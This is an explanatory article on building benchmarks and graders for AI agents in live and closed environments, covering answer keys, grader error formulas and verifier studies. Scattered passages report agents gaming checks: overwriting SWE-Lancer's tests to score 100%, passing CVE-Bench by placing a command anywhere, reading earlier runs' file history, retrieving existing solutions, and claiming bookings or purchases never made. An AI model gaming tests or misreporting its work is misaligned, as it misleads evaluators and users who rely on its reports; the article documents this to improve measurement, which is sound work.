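# Benchmarks with ground-truth answers for agents acting in live environments

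## What an answer key is, and what changes when the test subject acts

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them, used to measure and compare AI systems. Older benchmarks consist of questions. Their makers write the right answers beforehand in an answer key, and a system's score is the share of questions on which its answer agrees with the key. Many newer benchmarks test agents instead. An agent is an AI system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by opening web pages, filling in forms, editing files or typing commands. When it stops, it may have written an answer, but it may also have changed an account or reconfigured a machine, and the benchmark's makers must have decided which changes count as success.

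A user might ask an agent on an airline's website, "What does this ticket cost?" The agent looks up the fare and replies "$212". The answer key holds one number, and a few lines of code can compare the reply with it. If the user instead asks, "Change this booking to Thursday", the reply is weak evidence, because the agent may report a change it never made. The grader needs to check the airline's database, where the passenger should have one seat on Thursday's flight and no longer have the old one, and nobody else's booking should have changed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, has a nearly identical case, in which an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked" and the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* makes the same distinction between GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of questions that it describes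 as read-only, and its successor Gaia2, which it describes as read-and-write.

The environment is everything the agent can observe and change during the test, in this case the website and the database behind it. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, including the recorded sequence of steps, and the final state is the condition of the environment when the run ends. The grader compares the agent's result with the answer key. It can be a program, a person or a language model, which is then called a model judge. Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat each task. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The score depends on the scaffold as well as the language model. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it the task, carries out its tool calls and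 decides when to stop.

Ground truth is the correct answer, and the answer key is a record of it. If a $212 fare rises to $240 overnight, the key still lists $212, and an agent that correctly looks up the new price fails.

### Forms of key and places to test

Keys for agents take four forms: a stored answer, a required final state, a test program, or a set of criteria.

A stored answer is the easiest kind of key to check against, but also the most likely to fail a correct reply over a trivial difference. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first took CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published scientific results, it scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader had rejected "96.12" where the key held "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. If the matching is too loose, and the grader accepts any reply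 that contains the right string, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

For the changed booking, the natural key is a required final state. If the passenger did not say which Thursday flight they wanted, several final states are acceptable and the key has to allow all of them. It also has to cover records that the agent should have left alone. Otherwise, an agent that moves the booking but also cancels another passenger's will pass.

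The answer key for a coding task is usually a test program. The evaluator runs it on what the agent has built, and the agent passes if its program behaves as it should. Errors that the tests don't cover go undetected. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults in open-source software, some incorrect patches have passed. Once researchers accounted for them, they found that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were incorrect.

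Criteria are written conditions that an acceptable result must meet. They are used for requests that have many good answers, such as "find a decent hotel near the station." A person or a model judges whether the result meets them, which allows flexibility but adds a second source of error. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an outcome grade as a composite of the agent's agreement with the truth and the grader's ability to detect that agreement. Human labels are needed to separate the two.

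Where the test takes place matters as much as the form of the key. An evaluator can build a copy of the airline's site and run it on a private machine. For equipment such as network routers, the evaluator can use an emulation, which is software that reproduces the equipment's behaviour. Both are closed environments, which the evaluator owns, can reset before every run and can inspect in full. The alternative is to test on the live system, the airline's real site with its real customers. That site changes for reasons the evaluator does not control, and the evaluator often sees no more of it than any other visitor. Actions there also have real consequences, since testing the booking request would change a real passenger's booking.

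Drift is a change in the environment, after the answer key is written, that makes the key wrong or the task impossible. It can happen quickly. *EverydayBench* (2026) reports that on the live web, claims that were correct when an agent submitted them can lose their support before the grader checks them. Conventional tests avoid this problem because their tasks and answers stay fixed, so their makers can validate them once against a stable reference (Caban, *Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). On a live site, that validation may no longer hold once the site changes, and some evaluators use no answer key. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) surveys benchmarks and describes those with model judges as running against live services with no gold answer.

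### Two conditions for a valid test

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 prominent agent benchmarks and the faults that earlier researchers had reported, and condensed the results into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two core conditions. Task validity holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds if the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

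Each condition is an "if and only if", so each can fail in two ways. Task validity fails when an agent can use a shortcut. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive. Without the password, an agent could still list the archive's contents and overwrite them, so it could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Task validity also fails when nobody could succeed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop task about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

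Outcome validity depends on the grader and the key. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one such attack, the attacker makes the database pause and learns from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, but finding it there does not prove that the database executed it. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by 32.5%. The rejected "96.12" is an example of the opposite error, in which a grader marks a correct answer wrong.

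A score alone does not show which condition has failed, and low scores are the easiest to misread. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had honestly passed. Agents may score zero on such a task because they lack the ability it requires, or because the instructions are vague, the reference solution is broken, the environment is unreliable or the grader is faulty. When a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, Anthropic's engineers consider a broken task the most likely explanation. They recommend creating a reference solution, a known result that passes the grader, to prove that the task is possible.

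Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. The ten include some of the best-known agent tests. In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. WebArena's grader accepted padded or empty answers, and changes to outside websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld. The researchers chose the benchmarks for popularity and for coverage of different abilities, so the seven-in-ten rate can't be generalized to all benchmarks. Flaws in these benchmarks are arguably more worrying than flaws in a random sample would be, because AI companies quote these tests when they announce new models.

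In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues write that the setup should be fully reproducible and frozen when the benchmark is released, and they advise against relying on websites that keep changing. They also say that evaluators should clear everything left over from earlier tasks before starting a new one. This is sound advice for a closed copy, and not very hard to follow. Evaluators who test on live systems cannot follow it, because a frozen website is no longer live. They have to protect the answer key in some other way or accept that it will become outdated.

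### What grader errors do to a score

Graders make two kinds of mistake. A false pass is a failed run that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a successful run that it rejects. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *a* the share of failed runs that the grader accepts and *b* the share of successful runs that it rejects. The measured score *m* is then made up of the successes that the grader recognises and the failures that it lets through:

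$$m = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for model judges. It uses terms from medical testing, in which 1 − *b* is the judge's sensitivity and 1 − *a* is its specificity.

Suppose the grader accepts 10% of failed runs and rejects 5% of successful ones. An agent that truly succeeds half the time scores 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10, or 52.5%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 44%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the agents has shrunk from 10 points to 8.5. In general, an agent with a true success rate of *p* scores *m* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*, where *a* is the share of failed runs the grader accepts and *b* is the share of successful runs it rejects. The grader therefore multiplies every true difference between agents by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.85.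 Scores are too high for agents with a true rate below *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is two thirds in this example, and too low for agents above it.

If the evaluator knows *a* and *b*, they can recover the true rate as *p* = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Finding *a* and *b* requires people to label a sample of results by hand. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of wrong results and rejects 10% of correct ones, and about 200 labelled examples are needed to estimate the true rate with an interval ten percentage points wide.

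As long as both agents face the same error rates and the grader does better than chance, the better agent still scores higher on average. When the rates differ, the ranking can reverse. If the stronger agent in the example works in an unusual way, and the grader therefore rejects 25% of its successes instead of 5%, its score falls to 42.5%, below the weaker agent's 44%.

Model judges can rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 points better, but two model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because both were much less reliable on its answers than on the other model's. Correcting the scores with the same pair of error rates for both models increased those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The result is, if anything, more worrying because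 the test used plain questions and involved no agent.

Agent tests add another way for the rates to diverge. In a question-answering test, the grader compares a reply with a reference once, whatever the model did beforehand, but in an agent test the agent's own behaviour can determine whether grading happens at all. Liu (2026) traced such a case in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds, one general-purpose and one written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose scaffold trailed by 13 points. But the grader started only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often sent a last message and quit without triggering it. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised scaffold's runs and 51% of the general-purpose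 scaffold's, and the leaderboard counted ungraded runs as failures.

Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded every run by the benchmark's own rule. The general-purpose scaffold's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the two scaffolds tied overall. In the formula's terms, the pipeline had been rejecting about three in ten of that scaffold's passing runs and hardly any of its competitor's. Some of the recovered passes were easy to earn, since most come from tasks where a run passes if the database is unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the pass rate rose from 28% to 33%, and the records show the agent making the change.

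The frequency of such errors is harder to establish. Dong and colleagues used two model judges to review 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and two groups of human reviewers also checked 104 of them. They concluded that 10.7% were false fails and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others, so the same allowance for grader error can't be applied to every test. The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, so it is not the formula's *b*, which is a share of true successes. For an agent with a recorded score of 20% and no false passes, a 10.7% rate of false fails would mean that the grader had missed about three in ten true successes. The audit left out recorded successes, so it can't be used to estimate *a*.

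Two scores are comparable if the agents attempted the same task from the same starting state and the evaluator used the same key and the same version of the grader. Liu reports that after the maintainers of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, announced a corrected grader for a set of banking tasks, re-grading the old runs moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The starting state can differ between runs even in a closed environment. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the file history that earlier runs had left behind. On a live airline site, the evaluator cannot restore the starting state. If the first agent books the last seat on Thursday's flight, the second agent cannot carry out the same instruction.

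## Labelled agent runs: testing the ability to check finished work

A benchmark can avoid the problem of the last seat on Thursday's flight by not having the tested system act. The evaluator records agents at work once, has people label each run as a success or failure, and then asks the tested system to judge each recording. The human labels are the answer key. Such a benchmark measures the ability to check finished work, and it is mostly used to test the model judges that other benchmarks use as graders.

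### AgentRewardBench

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) describe *AgentRewardBench* as the first benchmark of this kind for web agents. It uses 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted copies of shops, forums and similar sites. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office workflows, and AssistantBench uses the real web. The language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL attempted the tasks. Llama 3.3 wasn't run on VisualWebArena because it can't process images, and two other tasks kept timing out. That left 1,302 runs, of which 1,106 form the test set.

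Six experts, all web-agent researchers, reviewed the runs in a viewer that showed each screenshot, each action and the agent's stated reasoning. They answered three yes-or-no questions per run: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They settled ambiguous cases by discussion. To check the labels, a second expert relabelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

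The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of twelve model judges and of the benchmarks' own rule-based graders, which are programs that check a run against a stored key. They report precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the grader accepted. The most precise model judge, GPT-4o reading a text outline of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The rule-based graders had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. In one run they wrongly failed, the user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, which didn't match the key because the key was just the name.

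The rules have higher precision than the GPT-4o judge, but precision depends on how often the agents succeed. The experts passed roughly 27% of the test runs. At that rate, the published figures imply that the judge accepted about 13% of failed runs and rejected 17% of successful ones, while the rules accepted about 4% and rejected 44%. With the same error rates, the judge's precision would have been 96% if the agents had succeeded 80% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, the measured difference between two agents would be about 70% of the true difference with the judge and 52% with the rules, if each grader's error rates were the same for every agent.

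The error rates were not the same for every agent, as the overall success rates (in percent) show:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0 | 38.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

GPT-4o's success rate was nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's according to the experts. It was three points lower under the rules, because GPT-4o's rate under the rules was only about half of the experts' figure, while Qwen's was nearly nine-tenths. GPT-4o led by less than four points according to the judge.

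Many of the judge's false passes came from relying on the agent's own account. A Qwen agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column opened one in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge passed it. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. Judges did far worse at detecting side effects. None had a precision much above 14%, so about six in seven of even the best judge's warnings were false. This is a serious weakness for using model judges on live sites, where side effects are real.

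Model judges have since exceeded 70% precision. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes separate criteria for each task before it sees the run. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. On the team's own set of labelled runs, it agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. It accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while WebJudge, an earlier judge for tests on live websites, accepted at least 22%. The team refined the design over 32 experiments against human labels, so it may do less well on runs from elsewhere.

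### When part of the run is out of sight

A judge's verdict depends partly on how much of a run the judge sees. Agents increasingly hand work to other agents or condense their own history, so a judge may receive only an outline of the run. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect on 2,203 stored items from four labelled benchmarks. They hid part of each run by replacing a block of tool calls with a single higher-level action, presenting a block as work delegated to another agent, or cutting the earlier history and leaving a marker in its place. They did not rerun anything, so the correct verdict on each run stayed the same.

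Seven models judged the runs under four procedures. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full run, 31.0% were lost when a single action replaced a block of calls, 30.9% under delegation, and 20.3% when the earlier history was missing. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but made 5.2% of those that had stayed correct wrong.

The 31% includes abstentions, which are often the right response to missing evidence. Only 13.4 of the 31.0 points were wrong verdicts, and the rest were cases where the judge gave no usable verdict. The split depends heavily on the procedure. With a block of calls hidden, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no usable verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no usable verdict in 24.0%.

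On the two benchmarks where a verdict amounts to approval or rejection, the direct judges also switched to approval on 41.3% of the bad runs when they saw a condensed version, after correctly rejecting the full version. They switched to rejection on only 6.6% of the good ones. Evaluators who show a judge condensed runs can therefore expect more false passes.

Hidden evidence does not explain all of the loss. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the steps still hidden recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact steps recovered 74% to 83%. Lucky guesses probably also contribute to the loss, since most direct judges scored between 55% and 62% on *ATBench* (2026), where guessing would score 50%. That benchmark of safe and unsafe runs supplied about a third of the items.

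### Veritas: writing the check before the run exists

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) study a harder version of the problem. A coding agent receives a task and its starting environment and must write a program that will later accept or reject other agents' attempts. It sees no attempts and no reference solution. A benchmark's author has a similar job, because they also have to write a rule before anyone has tried the task.

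Veritas gives an ordinary coding agent three aids. The first is a list of the evidence the program can read, such as the conversation and the database before and after. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations. The third is a set of nine short principles that the agent must follow, one of which is that an attempt that does nothing must fail. When the database and the conversation both bear on a requirement, the database takes precedence.

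In one banking task, a customer asks whether she qualifies for a fee rebate, and the agent has to verify her identity first. The researchers took a successful run and deleted the call that logs the verification. The program that the coding agent had written without Veritas still accepted the run because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation. The Veritas program checked the database for the verification record, found none, and rejected the run.

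To score the programs, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official graders on 1,009 attempts at 268 tasks. Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A missing verdict counts as wrong. All systems used the same language model. Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.47 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on TB-Science, a set of scientific tasks. The best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.73, 0.69, 0.39 and 0.47 on the same benchmarks, in the same order.

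These leads are small. The main comparison used one run per system, and two runs of the same ordinary agent on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, more than Veritas's lead there. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol as the language model, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks with usable results.

On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas programs rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the damaged attempts that the official tests also rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Recognising idle or broken work in advance was fairly easy compared with allowing for every correct solution. On two other benchmarks, the system could read both answers it had to compare before writing its program, and it picked the right one 92% and 98% of the time. Those items are short responses with no environment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests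 that seeing the work first helps a great deal.

### Two claims about checking

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei defines the asymmetry of verification as the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. But Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

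Checking a result can be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Agent tasks have milder versions of this problem. To confirm that an agent bought the cheapest suitable cereal, a checker has to look at the other cereals, which was most of the agent's work. For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, argues that reliably checking solutions, once easier than producing them, has become the harder problem, because models now produce complex programs readily while tests capture only part of what the user wanted.

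The other claim is that a test of checking is easier to build than a test of doing. This can be true even when checking is hard. In the banking example, the researchers knew what was wrong with the run because they had deleted the step themselves, but the program under test had to find the error.

The reason lies in what the answer key must cover. Let *S* be all the final states that agents might reach in a task, and let *t*(*s*) be the correct verdict on state *s*. For a checking test, the builder needs *t*(*s*) only for the few states that agents have already reached and the builder has chosen to include. For a performance test, the builder needs a rule *g* with *g*(*s*) = *t*(*s*) for every state in *S*, including states that only future agents will reach. (Where the steps matter as well as the result, *s* has to include them, and *S* becomes larger still.)

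People who build performance tests regularly miss some of the end states that would satisfy a task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a task in OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, where the agent added a column at position D but the test script checked only column C. In other tasks, the script failed agents for using typed commands instead of the graphical interface. One reviewer found 37 such false failures among one model's runs and another found 35, with 34 in common. The reviewers could look at each result and decide whether it met the request, without having to anticipate outcomes such as column D.

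A checking test also gives every system the same items. All twelve judges in AgentRewardBench saw the same 1,106 runs, so no judge had an easier starting state than another. This is especially useful for work on live sites. The AssistantBench agents visited 66 real domains, and later changes to those sites don't alter the stored screenshots and actions. Judging a stored run also doesn't change anything on the site, so the evaluator has nothing to reset between tests and can test another judge with little more work than running it.

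Finally, people can recheck a disputed label, as Dong and colleagues did in their audit of 150 recorded failures. The two model judges disagreed about the verdict or the kind of fault on 74 runs. People reviewed all 74, plus 30 on which the models had agreed. Two groups replayed the screenshots without seeing each other's answers, and where they differed, the majority of the four judgments decided. Once a label has changed, the evaluator can rescore every stored verdict without running an agent again. Performance tests sometimes allow regrading too, as Liu did with τ-bench, but Liu could replay the actions in a closed environment. On a live site, the state the agent left behind may be gone.

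The argument has limits. Somebody still has to run the agents the first time, and Lù and colleagues could do so because five teams had already built performance benchmarks. The two kinds of test also measure different abilities, since a judge that notices an unfinished purchase may be unable to complete one.

### How far to trust the labels

Answer keys that are easy to build can still be wrong. Suppose two experts label runs independently and err at the same rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 89.3% agreement means (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.893, which gives an error rate of about 5.7%. A perfect judge would then score only about 94% against one expert's labels. Discussion between the experts should lower the error rate, but mistakes they share don't show up as disagreement.

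People agree less on finer labels. For *ATBench*, three graduate students relabelled 50 unsafe runs by type of failure, and two of them matched the final labels on only 70% and 60% of the runs. The best model scored 16.5% on the same kind of label across the whole benchmark, so disagreement among people is not yet the main limit on model scores. It would matter much more for a model that scored 65%.

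Some disputes are about what the user wanted, and looking at the run more carefully won't settle them. For example, a user might ask for a table through Resy and the agent might book the same table through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users care about the table and would not mind the change of platform. Another team could reasonably label the run a failure, and a judge's score would then depend on which team's convention it shared.

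A builder can save the experts' time by using a performance benchmark's official verdicts as labels, but the grader's mistakes then become errors in the labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the official graders before relying on them. They gave each one a reference solution, an empty attempt and, where possible, near-misses such as a correct solution with one step removed. In τ²-bench, the grader gave the right verdict every time on 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 tasks it accepted at least one near-miss, and on the other 24 an empty attempt passed the database comparison. The researchers dropped those 57 tasks. If they had kept them, a judge that correctly rejected an empty attempt could have been marked wrong.

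Even the certified labels cover only the attempts that the researchers thought to include, most of which they constructed themselves. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced Gaia2, notes that altered copies of correct runs may not resemble what agents do, so it also tests its grader on 450 hand-labelled runs by actual agents.

Stored runs also become outdated. The agents in AgentRewardBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and many of their failures were obvious, such as opening the wrong product page. Newer agents can fail in ways that are not visible in the result. *The Verification Horizon* describes coding agents that retrieved an existing solution instead of repairing the fault themselves. In training, 72.3% of the runs with this behaviour passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all runs. The final patch may look perfect, so a judge has to read the steps to see that the solution was retrieved.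 After the Qwen team added filters for bad tasks and a monitor that reads the steps, the rate of illegitimate passes on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.6% to 0.6%.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as models improve. Its evidence comes from training, where a model gets better at exploiting whatever grader rewards it. A stored test set is less exposed to this problem as long as nobody trains judges on it, but a judge's score still reflects how well it grades runs by old agents. The benchmark's maintainers have to add runs by newer agents and pay experts to label them to keep it current.

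## Closed copies of websites and services, graded by their final state

Testing whether agents can do a task, and not just judge one, requires an environment where they can act. This is usually a closed copy of a website or a company's customer database.

### How the copies work

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a store's back office. The copies use open-source software of the kind behind many real sites and contain data sampled from such sites. They run in containers, which are packages of software that start in the same condition on any machine, and a script returns them to a fixed starting state. *WebArena* doesn't use live websites because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes would make comparisons between agents unfair.

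WebArena has 812 tasks. For tasks that involve finding information, the key is a stored answer. For tasks that involve changing a site, the key is a small program that finds the relevant content and checks it. One task is to post a question asking whether the user needs a car in New York. After the run, the program opens the newest post, and the agent passes if the post is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". The agent can use any method to create the post. But the program checks only that post, so an agent that also deleted somebody else's post would still pass.

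*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does not use a website. The agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a customer played by a language model, and has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with a goal state. The benchmark stores a list of correct actions, and, as Liu explains, the grader produces the goal state by resetting the data and carrying out those actions. An agent that reaches the same state by other actions also passes.

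### One booking change

Suppose the request is again "Change this booking to Thursday". The copied airline has two flights that Thursday, both with free seats, and the passenger has not said which one they want. The key then has to cover these records:

| Record | Before the run | Acceptable after the run |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's booking | Tuesday flight | Either Thursday flight, same passenger |
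| Free seats on the Tuesday flight | 3 | 4 |
| Free seats on the Thursday flights | 5 in the morning, 8 in the evening | One fewer on the chosen flight, no change on the other |
| Every other booking | As stored | As stored |

One way to grade this is to reduce the whole final database to a short code called a hash and compare it with the hash of the goal state. Any stray change alters the hash, so an agent that damages another passenger's booking fails. But a hash matches only one state. If two flights satisfy the request and the task's author hashed the state with the morning flight booked, an agent that books the evening flight fails too. The author can store a hash for each alternative, but if the database also records seat numbers, different seats produce different states, and there are 13 correct ones. Changing the request to "the first flight on Thursday" is often easier.

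The author also has to decide whether cancelling a booking and making a new one counts as changing the booking, because the database alone doesn't determine this. The passenger ends up on the right flight, but with a new booking number and perhaps a different fare.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a similar task in which a hotel customer wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must contain the request and the ticket must be marked as solved, with the correct resolution. The grader checks this final state by comparing hashes. The agent must also warn the customer that the room isn't guaranteed. That warning isn't recorded in the database, so a model judge answers yes or no to whether the agent gave it. Microsoft advises against checking the order of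 the agent's tool calls, because an agent may reasonably open the ticket first or retry a failed lookup.

### When the correct change is no change

Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. Zhu and colleagues found that 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks were like this. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored only 35%. For another 2% of the airline tasks, the stored answer was copied from the database and any reply containing it passed, so an agent could pass those tasks by printing the whole database.

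GPT-4o is now old, but the flaw doesn't depend on the model. A grader that checks only the final state can't distinguish an agent that read the policy and refused from one that crashed, so it has to check the reply too. That check can still go wrong, as it did in WebArena, which also has impossible tasks. The expected reply to these is "N/A", but Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's model judge accepted an empty reply as correct.

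Impossible tasks can also reward an agent for giving up easily. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognised 78% of the impossible tasks, up from 44% without the hint. It also gave up on 55% of the tasks that could be done, and its success rate on those fell from 13% to 9%. An overall score combines the two effects, so it depends partly on how many impossible tasks are in the benchmark.

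### WebArena after its repair

Zhu and colleagues estimated that accepting empty and padded answers inflated WebArena's results by 1.4% to 5.2%. *WebArena Verified*, a revised version of the benchmark, keeps the original sites. It checks all 812 tasks, rewrites ambiguous instructions and replaces the text matching. For the one agent it reports, false failures fell by about 11%.

In the new version, the agent must return a structured reply that names the kind of task, the data it found and a status. An agent that can't finish must choose a specific error code, such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an empty reply no longer passes. ServiceNow's release documentation, *WebArena-Verified*, describes a false pass that this prevents. An agent asked to retrieve data only opens the page where the data is. The original grader checked the page and passed the run, but the new one also requires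 the agent to have reported a retrieval. The new grader also converts dates, currencies and similar values to a common form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same answer.

The new grader reads a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site instead of querying the site after a run, so an evaluator can regrade an old run without starting the site. But this shifts grading from the site's final state back towards the agent's route. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested a system that can act through a site's programming interface instead of its pages. The system could create the required forum post, but the check would reject it because no browser had sent the expected request. The researchers went back to WebArena's outcome checks for such tasks. The recording is probably better evidence for agents that click through pages,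 but it makes comparisons with other kinds of agent unfair.

Even a closed copy can become partly unavailable over time. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the benchmark's copy of Wikipedia could no longer be downloaded.

The original grader remains in use, and with newer agents its false fails may matter more than its false passes. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset under four settings and had people review every run that the grader failed. The grader had accepted 26% to 31% of runs, and the review added between 5.5 and 8.5 percentage points. If all the recorded passes were correct, the grader had rejected between 15% and 25% of the real successes. (The reviewers didn't check the passes, so the audit can't show how many of those were wrong.)

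The errors also made a higher step limit look more harmful than it was for one version of the agent. Raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps seemed to reduce the number of solved tasks from 49 to 43, but after the review the numbers were 58 and 57.

### Comparing the states before and after

A key that describes only the goal can miss damage elsewhere, and a hash of the entire final state rejects legitimate alternatives. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, try to avoid both problems. They built copies of the programming interfaces of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their grader saves every table in the database before and after a run and lists the records the agent added, deleted or modified. The key is a set of conditions on that list. Each condition specifies a type of change, a table, the required field values and the number of records that should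 match. The key can also forbid side effects.

In one of the 224 tasks, the agent has to find two copies of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and, if the other mentions Argentina, tag it "Latin_America". A grader that only checked for the tag would pass an agent that had also deleted a third file by mistake. With a list of changes, the task's author can require that the agent delete the misfiled copy and no other file.

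For the Thursday booking, the list would contain one modified booking and two modified seat counts. The author could accept any Thursday flight without storing 13 final states, and could reject the run if any other booking appeared on the list. If the agent cancelled and rebooked, the list would show a deletion and an addition instead, which the author could allow or reject. Someone still has to think of these alternatives, because the method doesn't find them.

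Pysklo and colleagues criticise τ-bench for checking only the target state and not whether unrelated records changed. This seems too harsh, since an unrelated change would make a τ-bench run fail in tasks whose correct actions only read the database. The criticism applies much better to WebArena's check on the newest post.

### Matching every change the agent makes

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) grades the changes themselves. Agents work on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. People wrote 800 scenarios, each with an answer key that lists the smallest set of changes needed to complete the task. The verifier ignores steps that only read information, such as inbox searches. It then tries to match each step that changes something with a change in the key, and the run passes only if every required change has a match.

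The verifier makes four checks. First, the agent must have used the right tools the right number of times, with the right contents. Identifiers must match exactly, while a model judge compares free text such as the body of an email. Second, a change that depends on another must come after it, but independent changes may come in any order. Third, some changes must fall within a time window. Fourth, no required change may be missing.

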